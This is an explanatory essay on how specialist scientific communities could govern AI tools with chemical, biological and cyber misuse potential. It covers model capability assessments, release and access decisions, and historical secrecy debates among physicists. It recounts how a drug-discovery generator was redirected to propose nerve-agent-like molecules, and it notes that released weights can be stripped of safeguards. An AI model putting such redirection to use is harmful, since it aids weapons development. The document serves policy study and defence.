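# The Role of Chemists, Biologists and Other Specialist Communities in Governing AI Tools with Dangerous Uses

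## Who are the specialist communities, and which AI tools concern them?

Some artificial intelligence (AI) tools that help chemists find medicines, biologists design proteins and programmers repair software could also help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, or break into a computer network. Knowledge and tools that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends are usually called dual-use. Governing such a tool means deciding how to build and test it, who may have it and on what terms. AI companies and governments make most of these decisions today, but many of the people who best understand the hazards are chemists, biologists, security researchers and cryptographers who work outside AI.

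A specialist community consists of the practitioners of one such field and their societies, journals, employers and shared norms. These parts differ greatly in what they can do, so a proposal to give chemists a say is vague unless it specifies which chemists and through which body.

### The parts of a community

Individual practitioners hold most of the knowledge. Much of it is tacit, meaning practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to write down, such as seeing from the colour of a mixture that a reaction has gone wrong. A chemist acting alone can turn down a job or warn an employer, but can do little else.

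Learned societies, such as the American Chemical Society and Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry, are voluntary associations of practitioners. They hold conferences, publish research and write codes of ethics. Journals decide which results to print and in how much detail, though authors they reject can quickly post the same work online. Industry associations represent companies that sell chemicals, instruments and software.

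Expert advisers are specialists whom a government, company or international body picks for a panel. They contribute knowledge of their field but are not elected by its members. Fifteen such advisers wrote *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Some specialist communities, including doctors but not chemists, are also licensed professions. In the United States, a state board, usually made up mostly of doctors, licenses doctors, and practising without a licence is a crime. If the board withdraws a doctor's licence, the doctor has to stop treating patients in that state. This is self-governance (a profession making and enforcing rules for its own members) backed by law.

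Most countries do not license chemists, so anyone an employer will hire may work as one. Italy, Quebec and the Philippines do license them. A learned society can expel a member, but that person can keep working as a chemist. Employers can dismiss people, funders can cut off grants and journals can retract papers, but these bodies act separately and keep no common register of who is fit to practise. The usual explanation is that licensing protects patients and clients who cannot judge the work for themselves, and few chemists deal directly with the public. Legislators have mostly regulated dangerous substances and the sites that handle them, rather than chemists themselves. Biologists and security researchers are in much the same position.

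A licence would also cover less than it seems to. A medical licence covers treating patients, so a doctor does not need one to train a model that predicts poisons. Many of the people who write chemistry software are programmers, who would not be on a register of chemists.

### The tools

*General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes domain-specific models, which do a narrow set of tasks very well, from general-purpose models. General-purpose models, such as large language models, handle many kinds of task and are not built for one science. Here, chemical AI tools are systems built to predict, design or plan the making of molecules.

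Molecule generators are chemical AI tools that propose new molecules with properties the user specifies. A drug chemist might ask for one that blocks a certain enzyme, dissolves in water and does little harm to the liver. Someone looking for a poison would ask for more harm instead of less, and researchers demonstrated this reversal in 2021. Generators ease one step, choosing a substance.

Toxicity predictors estimate how poisonous a molecule is from its structure, often as the dose that would kill half of a group of test animals. Companies use them to rule out dangerous candidate molecules before making them, and a malicious user could use them to rank molecules by how harmful they are likely to be. A molecule predicted to be toxic may turn out to be harmless, unstable or impossible to make.

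A retrosynthesis tool works backwards from a target molecule to possible ways of making it, using patterns learned from records of past reactions. Chemists want software for this because the number of options grows so quickly. Alampara and colleagues cite work in which one type of reaction and a few hundred building blocks give tens of thousands of possibilities, and five types give about 10²². The tool also makes planning easier for a would-be poisoner. The OPCW listed the historical obstacles to making a chemical warfare agent: the need for starting materials, specialised equipment, supply chains, and long experience of troubleshooting and scaling up. A better plan does not supply the materials or the equipment, though the OPCW's advisers expected AI and automation together to reduce the need for experience.

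Biological design tools learn from biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. The best known is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Its public database covers more than 200 million proteins, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026). Researchers use these tools to look for enzymes, vaccines and gene therapies. Misuse would again involve designing something harmful, in this case a toxin or a change to a virus.

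Automated laboratories do the physical work of experiments. Customers of a cloud laboratory send instructions through a website, and machines at the provider's site carry them out. The OPCW's advisers cite a count of 15 organisations that run such laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, the machines also choose the next experiment. King reserves the term for a closed loop, in which each result determines what the machines try next, so a robot that only follows a fixed protocol does not qualify. Both kinds of laboratory greatly help scientists who lack a well-equipped one of their own. They might also help a malicious user who lacks a laboratory and the skill to work in one, because they make physical production easier. Unlike a private laboratory, however, these services can keep a record of every job.

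General-purpose models are harder to assign to one specialist community because they can help with almost every step. Students and researchers ask them to explain a method, find papers, write code or work out why an experiment failed. A malicious user could ask for the same help, and troubleshooting may matter most, since beginners usually give up when experiments fail. Developers can also connect a language model to other tools. ChemCrow, one of King's examples, links one to specialist chemistry software, and Coscientist used one to plan and run chemistry experiments on automated equipment.

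The models that find software flaws are mostly general-purpose models too. Security researchers use them to find and repair a flaw before anyone else notices it. An attacker would use the same discovery to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The attacker does not need to buy chemicals or make anything in a lab, so fewer outsiders have a chance to stop the attack before it does harm.

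### How capable the general-purpose models are

Two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, published detailed assessments of their models in September 2026. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new one. The model scored 69.2% on the company's organic chemistry test, which includes predicting reaction products and designing multi-step routes, compared with 64.3% for its predecessor, Mythos 5.

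The human ratings are more informative than that score, but messier. Anthropic asked specialists to work with the model on weapons scenarios and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The biologists' median was 2, and no expert gave a 4. Reviewers also found that the model made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more and gave yields and doses that proved to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch such mistakes, while others carried them forward. This is some evidence that expertise still helps someone trying to misuse the model, though three chemists are too few to establish how much.

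OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "High" for biology and chemistry, the company's level for meaningful help to novices in creating known severe threats. Astra scored 55.8% on 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with an average of 22.1% for human virologists. On open-ended questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, it scored 41.4%, below the 54% benchmark that OpenAI derived from the stronger scientists in a group of 19. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, beat every human expert on four knowledge tests run by the non-profit SecureBio, but SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the model still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

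Almost all of these numbers come from biology. OpenAI also uses its biological tests as indicators for chemistry, reasoning that biological threats are potentially more severe, and Anthropic's automated weapons tests are biological. A chemist who wants to know how much current models help with chemical weapons has little evidence beyond a general organic chemistry score and the opinions of three experts who disagreed.

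The clearest results are in software security. OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" in this area, meaning that it can find unknown flaws and build working exploits for many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In a test built from flaws made public after the model's training data ended, Astra also found and exploited two unreported flaws.

### Who decides at each stage

A tool passes through five stages between raw data and a possible physical product, and different people make the decisions at each one.

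| Stage | The decision | Who makes it now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | What the model learns from, and what to leave out | The developer |
| Testing | Which dangers to look for, and what result is too dangerous | The developer, with outside testers by invitation |
| Release | Whether to publish the tool, sell access or hold it back | The developer, sometimes at a government's request |
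| Use | Who may have an account, and which requests to refuse | The company that hosts the tool; for a downloaded tool, the user |
| Physical production | Whether to supply materials or run the experiment | Chemical suppliers, DNA makers and laboratory operators, within national law |

Chemists have already shaped the training data, mostly without meaning to, by publishing their results. Alampara and colleagues describe how developers can either filter a huge pool of text, often from the web, or build a smaller data set for a particular problem. Specialists sometimes help with the filtering. For example, experts supplied the labels used to check the automatic filter that selected chemistry papers for ChemPile, a large open collection of chemistry data.

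A pre-release evaluation tests a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before the developer makes it available. It usually includes red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to misuse the system or make it fail. Most leading developers now publish accounts of their chemical and biological tests (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*). Publication lets outsiders criticise the methods, but usually only after the developer has decided whether to release the model.

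Release is the hardest stage to undo, and much depends on whether the developer releases the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A university group with a small retrosynthesis tool can often post the weights without asking anyone. Companies with large models tend to keep the weights private and sell access. Anthropic offers one set of weights as both Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards and is available to everyone, and Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users. Giving vetted users abilities withheld from the general public is called trusted access. Governments have also begun to influence releases. In June 2026, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request.

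Checks on users vary widely. The OPCW found that some vendors of retrosynthesis tools do little or nothing to verify who their customers are. Open-source versions run on the user's own computer, so no vendor sees the requests. This makes checks on physical production more important. Production has several control points, which are steps towards harm where someone can check or refuse. One is the purchase of materials, where makers of DNA or chemicals can use synthesis screening to check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is.

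### Four degrees of authority

Specialists can be involved in these decisions to very different degrees. Managers often sort the people involved in a task into those who are responsible, accountable, consulted and informed, and the OPCW drew up a chart of this type for its own adoption of AI. For specialist communities, a more useful scale runs from being informed, to being consulted, to sharing a decision, to holding a veto.

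Suppose a university group has built a retrosynthesis tool and plans to publish the weights, and a national chemical society has a panel of five chemists who worry about nerve agents. The group informs the panel if it tells them what the tool does and when it will appear. It consults the panel if it gives them the tool three months early and asks for advice, though it may still ignore that advice. The two share the decision if the group can publish only on terms that both accept, in which case the panel could insist on a hosted version with checks on users. With a veto, the panel can stop publication by itself, but it cannot write the terms or order the group to build something safer. A veto therefore gives the panel more power to prevent a release than a shared decision does, but it can leave the panel with less influence over the form the release takes.

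The quickest way to distinguish degrees of expert involvement is to ask what happens when the experts say no. By this standard, much of the expert involvement in the 2026 assessments is consultation. OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts about the danger thresholds for its newest biology tests, then set the thresholds itself. SecureBio chose its own methods when it examined GPT-5.6 Sol but had no power to hold back the model's release.

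## Why involve specialists before any harm has occurred?

In 2020 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited a small North Carolina company to give a talk on how someone could misuse AI built for drug discovery. The company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, looks for drugs for rare and neglected diseases. The talk was for a conference the laboratory hosts every two years on scientific developments that might affect the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist there, soon thought of trying such misuse with their own software.

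The company's molecule generator normally marks a candidate down when a toxicity predictor flags it. Ekins and Urbina had it mark such candidates up instead, and steered it towards compounds like the nerve agent VX. In under six hours, on a 2015 Mac, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met the threshold they had set. These included VX and other known chemical warfare agents, none of which were in the training data. Many of the others were new, and the predictor rated some of them as more toxic than VX. The company made none of the molecules and did not check whether anyone could.

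Ekins and Urbina published the result in 2022 with two co-authors who worked in arms control, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and Cédric Invernizzi of Spiez Laboratory. They wrote of misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us," even though the company had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins. They had assumed that security was a concern for people who handle germs and poisons, whereas they worked on computers. The chemists already knew enough to see the problem, but they didn't consider it until someone from outside drug discovery asked.

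### The authors' proposals and their uptake

The 2022 paper called for scientific conferences to discuss the problem and for companies to agree on a code of conduct modelled on the Hague Ethical Guidelines for chemists. It suggested a hotline for reporting anyone who was developing toxic molecules without a medical purpose, and more ethics training, especially for computing students. It also proposed that model owners use waiting lists to check users' credentials before granting access, and that they provide access through an application programming interface (API). With an API, users send requests to a model on its owner's server, so the owner keeps the weights and can see the requests. The company promised to put restrictions or an API on any model it offered to the public.

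A year later the same four authors published ten recommendations, which Ekins lists in a later set of slides, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. The first four are about people: learn from the Hague guidelines, consult AI ethics institutes and other experts, teach ethics to computing students, and train company scientists to recognise dual use. The fifth is to keep a human in the loop. The next three are waiting lists, APIs, and training models on data that stays encrypted (which Ekins calls federated learning). The ninth is for authors to disclose the potential for dual use in their publications. The last is regulation, in industry and universities, to limit access to tools, knowledge and expertise.

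Endorsements came quickly, including from a workshop on AI that the OPCW and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry held in The Hague in June 2022, with Ekins as the first invited speaker. Saeed, Hotchkiss and colleagues report in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chemistry* (2023) that the workshop ended with calls for talks with AI ethics institutes and more training for scientists. Its conclusion on software was only that more security "may be appropriate".

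Developers of tools have adopted the recommendations less consistently. The developers of *SynAsk*, a language model for organic synthesis, say that it flags questions about hazardous substances, warns users instead of answering in detail, and can suspend those who persist. That is close to what the 2022 paper recommended for an API. *HybridMolGen*, which describes a molecule generator, follows the advice on disclosure by acknowledging that the same method could produce toxic compounds, and it adds mandatory toxicity filters. But it also promises to release the trained model for download, in a form that needs less than 16 gigabytes of memory, and a user who has the files can try to remove the filters.

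The ten recommendations probably explain little of this. The idea of using waiting lists and APIs came from AI companies (the 2022 paper cites OpenAI's handling of its GPT-3 language model), so Anthropic's current offer of trusted access is not evidence that anyone took the chemists' advice. Some companies use federated learning in drug discovery, but mainly because it lets them train a model together without showing rivals their data. There is little sign of the hotline, or of general regulation of chemistry software.

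### Is a predicted poison a weapon?

Critics replied within weeks that the experiment had shown much less than the headlines suggested, because the molecules existed only as entries in a file. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that such programmes had shown "time and again" that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. She thought regulation was premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help produce a weapon.

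The fullest rebuttal came from von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*. He argued that no model of the time could reliably predict whether a molecule was feasible and affordable to make, and that the generator accounted for toxicity but not for the many other properties a weapon needs. He also saw little demand for new nerve agents, since the old ones are lethal enough for anyone who wants them. *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, an Asimov Press essay by the cancer researcher Chris Bassil, adds a comparison with drug discovery. AI has not been enough to produce miracle cures because so many difficult steps follow the design, and Bassil argues that it probably won't be enough to produce apocalyptic poisons for the same reason.

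There is also reason to doubt the toxicity scores. The 2022 paper reported that the generated molecules lay in a region of chemical space quite separate from the compounds used to train the toxicity predictor, which were mainly pesticides, pollutants and drugs. The paper presented this as a sign of how far the generator had moved from those compounds, but predictors are least reliable on molecules unlike those they were trained on. Connor Coley, who builds such software at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the same general point at the Hague workshop. He said that the dual-use concern was obvious but "should not be overblown", and that retrosynthesis programs worked well on medicine-like compounds but poorly on nerve agents.

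These objections are mostly right, but they don't eliminate the concern. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, points out that the experiment established how easily someone can redirect a generator and how much it then produces, and that the hazard does not depend on whether those particular molecules are toxic. Alampara and colleagues agree with the critics that equipment, regulated ingredients and tacit knowledge limit the danger for now, but they expect general-purpose models to weaken those limits. Von Csefalvay himself called the idea obvious to anyone in computational drug design. If so, the field knew that its tools could also design harmful molecules, and hardly anyone in it had publicly discussed what to do about that.

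### An argument from irreversibility

The case for involving specialists early rests on four premises, each partly true: developers cannot recall weights or methods once they have released them; designs are easiest to change at the start; specialists can foresee at least some misuse; and if nobody acts until the first disaster, the rules that follow will be crude and the public will trust the field less.

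Irreversibility is the easiest to state exactly. Suppose that a tool would bring benefits worth *B* over its lifetime, that there is a probability *p* that it is dangerous, and that a dangerous release would do harm worth *L*. Releasing it now is worth *B* − *pL* on average. Suppose instead that the developers wait a year, lose that year's benefits *b*, learn for certain whether the tool is dangerous, and release it only if it is safe. That is worth (1 − *p*)(*B* − *b*). Waiting is better when

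*p*(*L* − *B*) > (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *B* is 100, *b* is 10, *L* is 1,000 and *p* is 2%. Releasing now has a positive value of 80, but waiting is worth 88.2. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed choices of this kind in 1974, using the development of wild land as their example. They called the extra value of keeping the choice open "quasi-option value", and it exists only because the decision to release cannot be undone.

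Delaying release is worse than releasing at once if the developers learn nothing during the year and then release the tool anyway, because the same calculation gives them 90 − 20 = 70. So the argument supports delay only when somebody uses the time to investigate the danger, and for a chemical tool that person has to understand chemistry. Nobody knows *p*, and expert forecasts are a poor substitute for data.

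*L* also has to mean the harm that this release adds. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals built its generator on methods much like those in free software, and von Csefalvay thought this kind of misuse had been possible "for a very long time". If an equally good tool is already online, withholding another one protects nobody. A government with its own chemists could also rebuild most tools. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, accept this and aim their safeguards at lone individuals and small groups with moderate resources. Irreversibility therefore matters most when a release goes well beyond what people can already download, and very little when many similar tools are available.

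### Early changes are cheap, but do they work?

Filtering training data is an early precaution that takes little effort. Before training *BatGPT-Chem*, a language model for chemistry, its developers searched the data for known toxic, addictive and explosive compounds and removed the entries they found, which made up 0.0002% of the total. Once a model has learned from such entries, removing their influence means retraining it or altering its weights, and after a public release the developers can't make those changes to every copy.

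Removing two entries in a million has almost no downside, but it may not achieve much either. In the 2021 experiment, the model generated nerve agents although its training data contained none. Campbell and colleagues explain that a model that has learned how a property varies across ordinary molecules can extend the trend to the kinds of molecules that developers removed. Searching the data for the names of known poisons would also miss poisons that nobody has named.

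Their alternative is to leave the sensitive region in the data but add errors to it, replacing some molecules with similar ones so that a model trained on the altered data becomes unreliable there and stays fairly accurate elsewhere. In tests on artificial data, and on a real data set about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this worked better than leaving the sensitive entries out. These results don't establish that it would work as well for toxicity. Toxicity predictors also exist to stop chemists from harming people by accident, and a predictor that is deliberately wrong about the worst poisons is less useful for that.

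Safeguards are easier to build when developers decide on them early, and some can only be built then, but an early decision does not ensure that a safeguard works. A developer who consults a toxicologist at the start can at least find out that a keyword filter is weak while there is still time to try something else.

### Can specialists see misuse coming?

The 2021 experiment appears to be evidence against this premise. Ekins and his colleagues were experts in exactly the right subject, yet they missed the problem for years, until experts who worked on weapons prompted them to consider it. After that, one conversation and one night of computing were enough. Knowing a field seems to be separate from habitually asking how it could be misused, and a specialist community with plenty of expertise may hardly ever ask.

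Protein designers repeated the pattern. *There's a 'ChatGPT' for biology. What could go wrong?*, a 2023 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by researchers from the drug-discovery paper, describes their déjà vu. They looked at the papers introducing ProtGPT2 and ProGen, two AI models that write new protein sequences, and found no evidence that either team had considered misuse. The essay also gives an example of foresight. In 2006 the biosecurity experts Jonathan Tucker and Craig Hooper warned about engineered protein toxins and said the risk was limited partly by a lack of computing power for designing new proteins. By 2023 that limit had largely gone. Tucker and Hooper had not predicted when this would happen, but they had identified computing power as something to monitor.

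Sam Weiss Evans, who studies the governance of security risks in science, argues in *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology) that developers should be alerted to security risks at the start of the design cycle, instead of whenever they "just happen to be invited" to a security conference. He points to organisations that already do something similar. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency has set up advisory groups on ethics and dual use for some programmes while managers were still designing them, and these groups changed the calls for funding. The Joint Genome Institute, a US government facility, includes security and social science experts when it reviews proposals. Such schemes can ensure that someone asks about security risks, but they cannot guarantee a good answer.

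A sceptic can reply that the answers have often been speculation. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the studies then available and found them immature and often speculative. One early study had given language models to students without scientific training and concluded that the models would spread access to pandemic agents, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. When the RAND Corporation added that comparison, with 45 participants, the teams with a language model did not write significantly better attack plans. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models available at the time posed no immediate risk.

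That was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024, but newer models have made it out of date. The assessments that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September 2026 no longer rule out that models could meaningfully help people with little training. So the people who raised the alarm in 2023 predicted the models' progress better than their evidence justified. Anyone who had waited for a statistically significant result before designing tests would have started late. Still, not every speculative warning deserves a rule. *Virologist Opinions*, a paper on AI and hazardous biological research, cautions that theoretical potential for misuse, taken alone, may overstate a risk. But a plausible, poorly tested warning usually calls for a better test, and specialists are needed to design one.

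### What happens after a disaster?

The fourth premise appeals to self-interest. In NCBiotech's *Collaborations Pharmaceuticals Featured in New Netflix Documentary, Highlights Risks of AI*, Ekins warned that if AI backfired, the damage would affect everyone in the field. The 2022 paper had raised concerns about public shaming and falling investment, and noted that one bad actor would be enough to cause harm.

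The fear of crude rules has some historical basis. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, and after several alarming scientific papers, the US government could have rethought how it oversaw biology. According to Evans, it drew hard boundaries instead. It focused its policies on pathogens and on knowledge that someone could directly misuse, and paid little attention to less familiar hazards such as combinations of AI and biology. Officials spent most of their effort on research they already knew to be worrying.

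Rules written after an attack tend to fit that attack, and can be too strict about it and too lax about everything else. But a crisis can also prompt sensible measures. The security scholar Margaret Kosal, quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, hopes that the excitement about AI will lead governments to enforce biosecurity policies that they needed long before. Bassil makes a similar point by citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant might have been a good thing if it frightened people away from something worse. A harmless demonstration can frighten people in the same way without an accident or attack, and that may be the best defence of what Ekins and Urbina did.

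Acting early does not guarantee good rules. Von Csefalvay feared that publicity alone would produce regulation that hindered research without making anyone safer. Kosal expected American rules to be attached to federal grants, and so to apply mainly to basic research at universities. She thought a company selling DNA from a country with weak enforcement was a likelier source of trouble, and the rules would not affect it.

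### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is young, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on motor cars in the early twentieth century, which could still have changed a great deal about motoring but thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

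Collingridge's dilemma threatens the argument for early involvement. He accepts the first two of its four premises, that control is easiest early on, but denies that anyone will learn from forecasting what to control. The argument therefore depends most on its third premise, about foresight, which is the weakest of the four.

AI tools fit the dilemma imperfectly. Cars took decades to become entrenched, but a model can become uncontrollable in an afternoon if its developer publishes the weights, perhaps before anyone has come to depend on it. Early ignorance is also not always as deep as it was for the motor commissioners. In 2021, people could discover that a generator could run in reverse by asking the question and testing it overnight, without predicting how society would change. Specialists can often discover hazards in what a tool can do before it is released, but they are not much better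 placed than the commissioners were to foresee hazards that depend on how millions of people will use it and what else will be invented.

Controlling research too early can also harm people, though they are harder to identify. Before the experiment, Urbina and his colleagues had used the same generator to look for medicines that act on the same enzyme as VX, and such drugs can help treat Alzheimer's disease. Bassil recalls that doctors who studied soldiers exposed to mustard gas noticed its effect on white blood cells, which led to early treatments for leukaemia and lymphoma. A rule that kept researchers away from anything resembling a chemical weapon would have blocked both lines of work. Campbell and colleagues add that precaution can defeat its own purpose by preventing research that protects people from a more likely danger.

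Early rules can also lock in the wrong definition of a risky model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI identified such models partly by the amount of computing used to train them, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. But *AI and biosecurity* (2024) pointed out that a model able to run laboratory experiments by itself might matter just as much even if it was trained on no biological data. The article recommends giving regulators limited freedom to revise the definition, and warns that trying to control a vast range of AI research would probably do more harm than good. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* would narrow the focus further by prioritizing abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as a pandemic, and testing for them before deployment.

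### Warnings that spread the idea

Public warnings about a danger also reach people who might want to cause it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls one version of this an attention hazard. Drawing attention to an idea can add to the risk even if the idea is already public, because it singles that idea out from thousands of others. For example, in 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison found the document on an al-Qaeda computer he had bought in Kabul and published it in 2004.

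Ekins's slides record that the drug-discovery authors censored their own paper, that Spiez Laboratory approved it before submission, and that the editor and reviewers then cut more. But they could withhold only the details, because the warning could not be given without its central idea, that a generator will look for poisons if its user rewards toxicity. That idea fits in a sentence, and newspapers and broadcasters around the world repeated it. In September 2026, *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, still had the six hours and the 40,000 molecules in its headline.

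Within months of the publicity, Ekins had briefed the White House, taken a phone call from the FBI, and spoken in Paris to the Australia Group, a club of governments that coordinates export controls on chemical and biological materials. Those are the right people to tell, and most of them would presumably not have heard from a small company in North Carolina otherwise. Computational chemists learned little that was technically new, if von Csefalvay is right, but they could no longer say that misuse had never occurred to them. The coverage may also have taught something to people with bad intentions, and nobody can measure how much. Ekins himself seems unsure whether the benefits outweighed that risk. "Publishing led to increased engagement on dual use," one of his slides reads, "but should it have even happened?"

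A private warning would have been better if there had been someone to receive it. When a security researcher finds a flaw in a program, its maker can usually repair it before the public hears. But hundreds of companies and university groups build molecule generators, and no single body could have fixed every tool or even written to every developer. Specialists already involved in designing such tools could have raised the matter quietly with the developers. This is another reason to involve specialists early, and it has little to do with forecasting. If a channel already exists when someone discovers a danger, that person does not have to choose between staying silent and going public.

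### Measures that developers can undo

Collingridge advised people to choose technologies and policies that they could correct later, watch for mistakes, and limit the damage from mistakes, rather than rely on better prediction, which he did not think would solve his dilemma. For an AI tool, this means releasing it in stages. The developers might test it privately, then let a few vetted chemists use it on a server, then admit more users, and publish the weights last or not at all. They can reverse any stage except publishing the weights. OpenAI released GPT-3 in stages, starting with a waiting list and dropping it once other safeguards were in place. Ekins told Scientific American that an API for a molecule generator could return only molecules with low predicted toxicity and cap the number that each user generates.

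Releasing a tool in stages changes the earlier calculation. If the tool proves dangerous, the loss falls from *L* to the harm done before the developers switch it off. Some users get the benefits in the meantime, so staging sacrifices less than a complete delay would. Rules can work the same way if they have an expiry date or a scheduled review. Evans would like governments to treat oversight as a series of experiments, trying different arrangements on a small scale and recording what they learn.

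A trial without misuse during a staged release is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If none of *n* users misuses a tool in a year, the true yearly rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, according to a statistical rule of thumb that uses the usual 95% confidence level. A year without misuse among 3,000 users is therefore compatible with a rate of one misuser in every thousand, which would mean 100 a year among 100,000 users. The number could be higher still after a general release, because vetted users are likely to behave better than the public. Developers learn more from a trial if specialists spend it attacking the tool and reading the record of requests, since a chemist may recognise a suspicious series of questions that looks harmless to a programmer.

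Somebody must run the server, check the users and read the logs for as long as the tool is in use. That takes money that a large AI company has and a university group may not, whereas uploading the weights is free. HybridMolGen's developers promised to release trained models for a reasonable reason, which was that tools that need a lot of computing tend to end up with rich institutions.

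## How have scientists handled dangerous knowledge in the past?

Scientists had to decide what to do with dangerous discoveries long before AI tools existed. Fields sometimes held back their own results and sometimes fought people who wanted restraint. This section compares five episodes by asking who acted, how early, with what authority, what changed, and who had no say.

### Physicists and the chain reaction

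In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England, thought of a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. If a neutron struck a nucleus and made it give off two neutrons, those could strike two more nuclei, then four, and so on. Szilard saw that such a chain reaction might power a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists share results of this kind only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable, and because Szilard had patented it, they suspected he wanted money. Szilard had expected this resistance, writing that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action."

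The question became urgent after chemists in Berlin split uranium at the end of 1938. A chain reaction was possible only if each split nucleus released enough neutrons to split at least one more. In early 1939 just two groups were trying to detect those neutrons, one around Szilard and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in New York and one around Frédéric Joliot in Paris. Fermi first responded to the idea of secrecy with "Nuts!", but later agreed to accept a majority decision.

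On 31 March, Szilard's friends telegraphed a plan to Paris that was meant to let physicists delay publishing their discoveries without losing credit for them. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt proved who was first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists backed the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along with it despite his doubts.

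Joliot replied that he wanted to publish at once. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, attributes this to one letter that had already appeared in an American journal. In Weart's fuller reconstruction, the French had seen a news report that wrongly credited Americans with publishing the discovery first. They feared losing priority, and with it money for research on nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also expected copies of the papers to reach Germany whatever they did, and they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as they knew, was promoted by two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group.

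Szilard had not helped his own case. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls telling Joliot in February that nobody should publish if the neutrons appeared. The letter that Weart summarises was more tentative. Szilard wrote that nobody had reached a decision and that a telegram would follow if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a telegram, and the French assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea.

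Joliot's group published its estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission on 22 April 1939. Physicists in Britain and Germany promptly alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

A less ambitious scheme succeeded in 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on the National Research Council, part of the US National Academy of Sciences, to set up a review of papers for American journals only. Editors sent him fission papers they were unsure about publishing, and he circulated them by post to a small panel and told the editors whether to print them. He promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April, while Weart says he found the method around the beginning of June. By June, German troops were overrunning France, and physicists who would have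 refused such a review six months earlier agreed to it.

No law required any of this. When Szilard had asked the government's uranium committee to do something about secrecy, an admiral had suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Weart writes that the government took no part in the review, but Smyth's list of panel members includes a government official, Lyman Briggs, who ran both the US Bureau of Standards and the uranium committee.

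The most valuable secret was probably a measurement that Fermi made just before the review began and kept quiet only because a senior colleague asked him to. It showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it as a moderator, a material that slows neutrons to help keep the chain reaction going. German physicists got this measurement wrong and relied instead on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publication might have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but the German project was also small and short of money. Secrecy also had a drawback, because silence can be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

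The physicists deliberately excluded colleagues in the dictatorships, and nobody consulted the public. Young researchers had the most to lose because they had not yet established their reputations. Szilard wanted a fund to supplement their salaries, but the government committee did not act on the proposal.

### Chemists against a ban on gas

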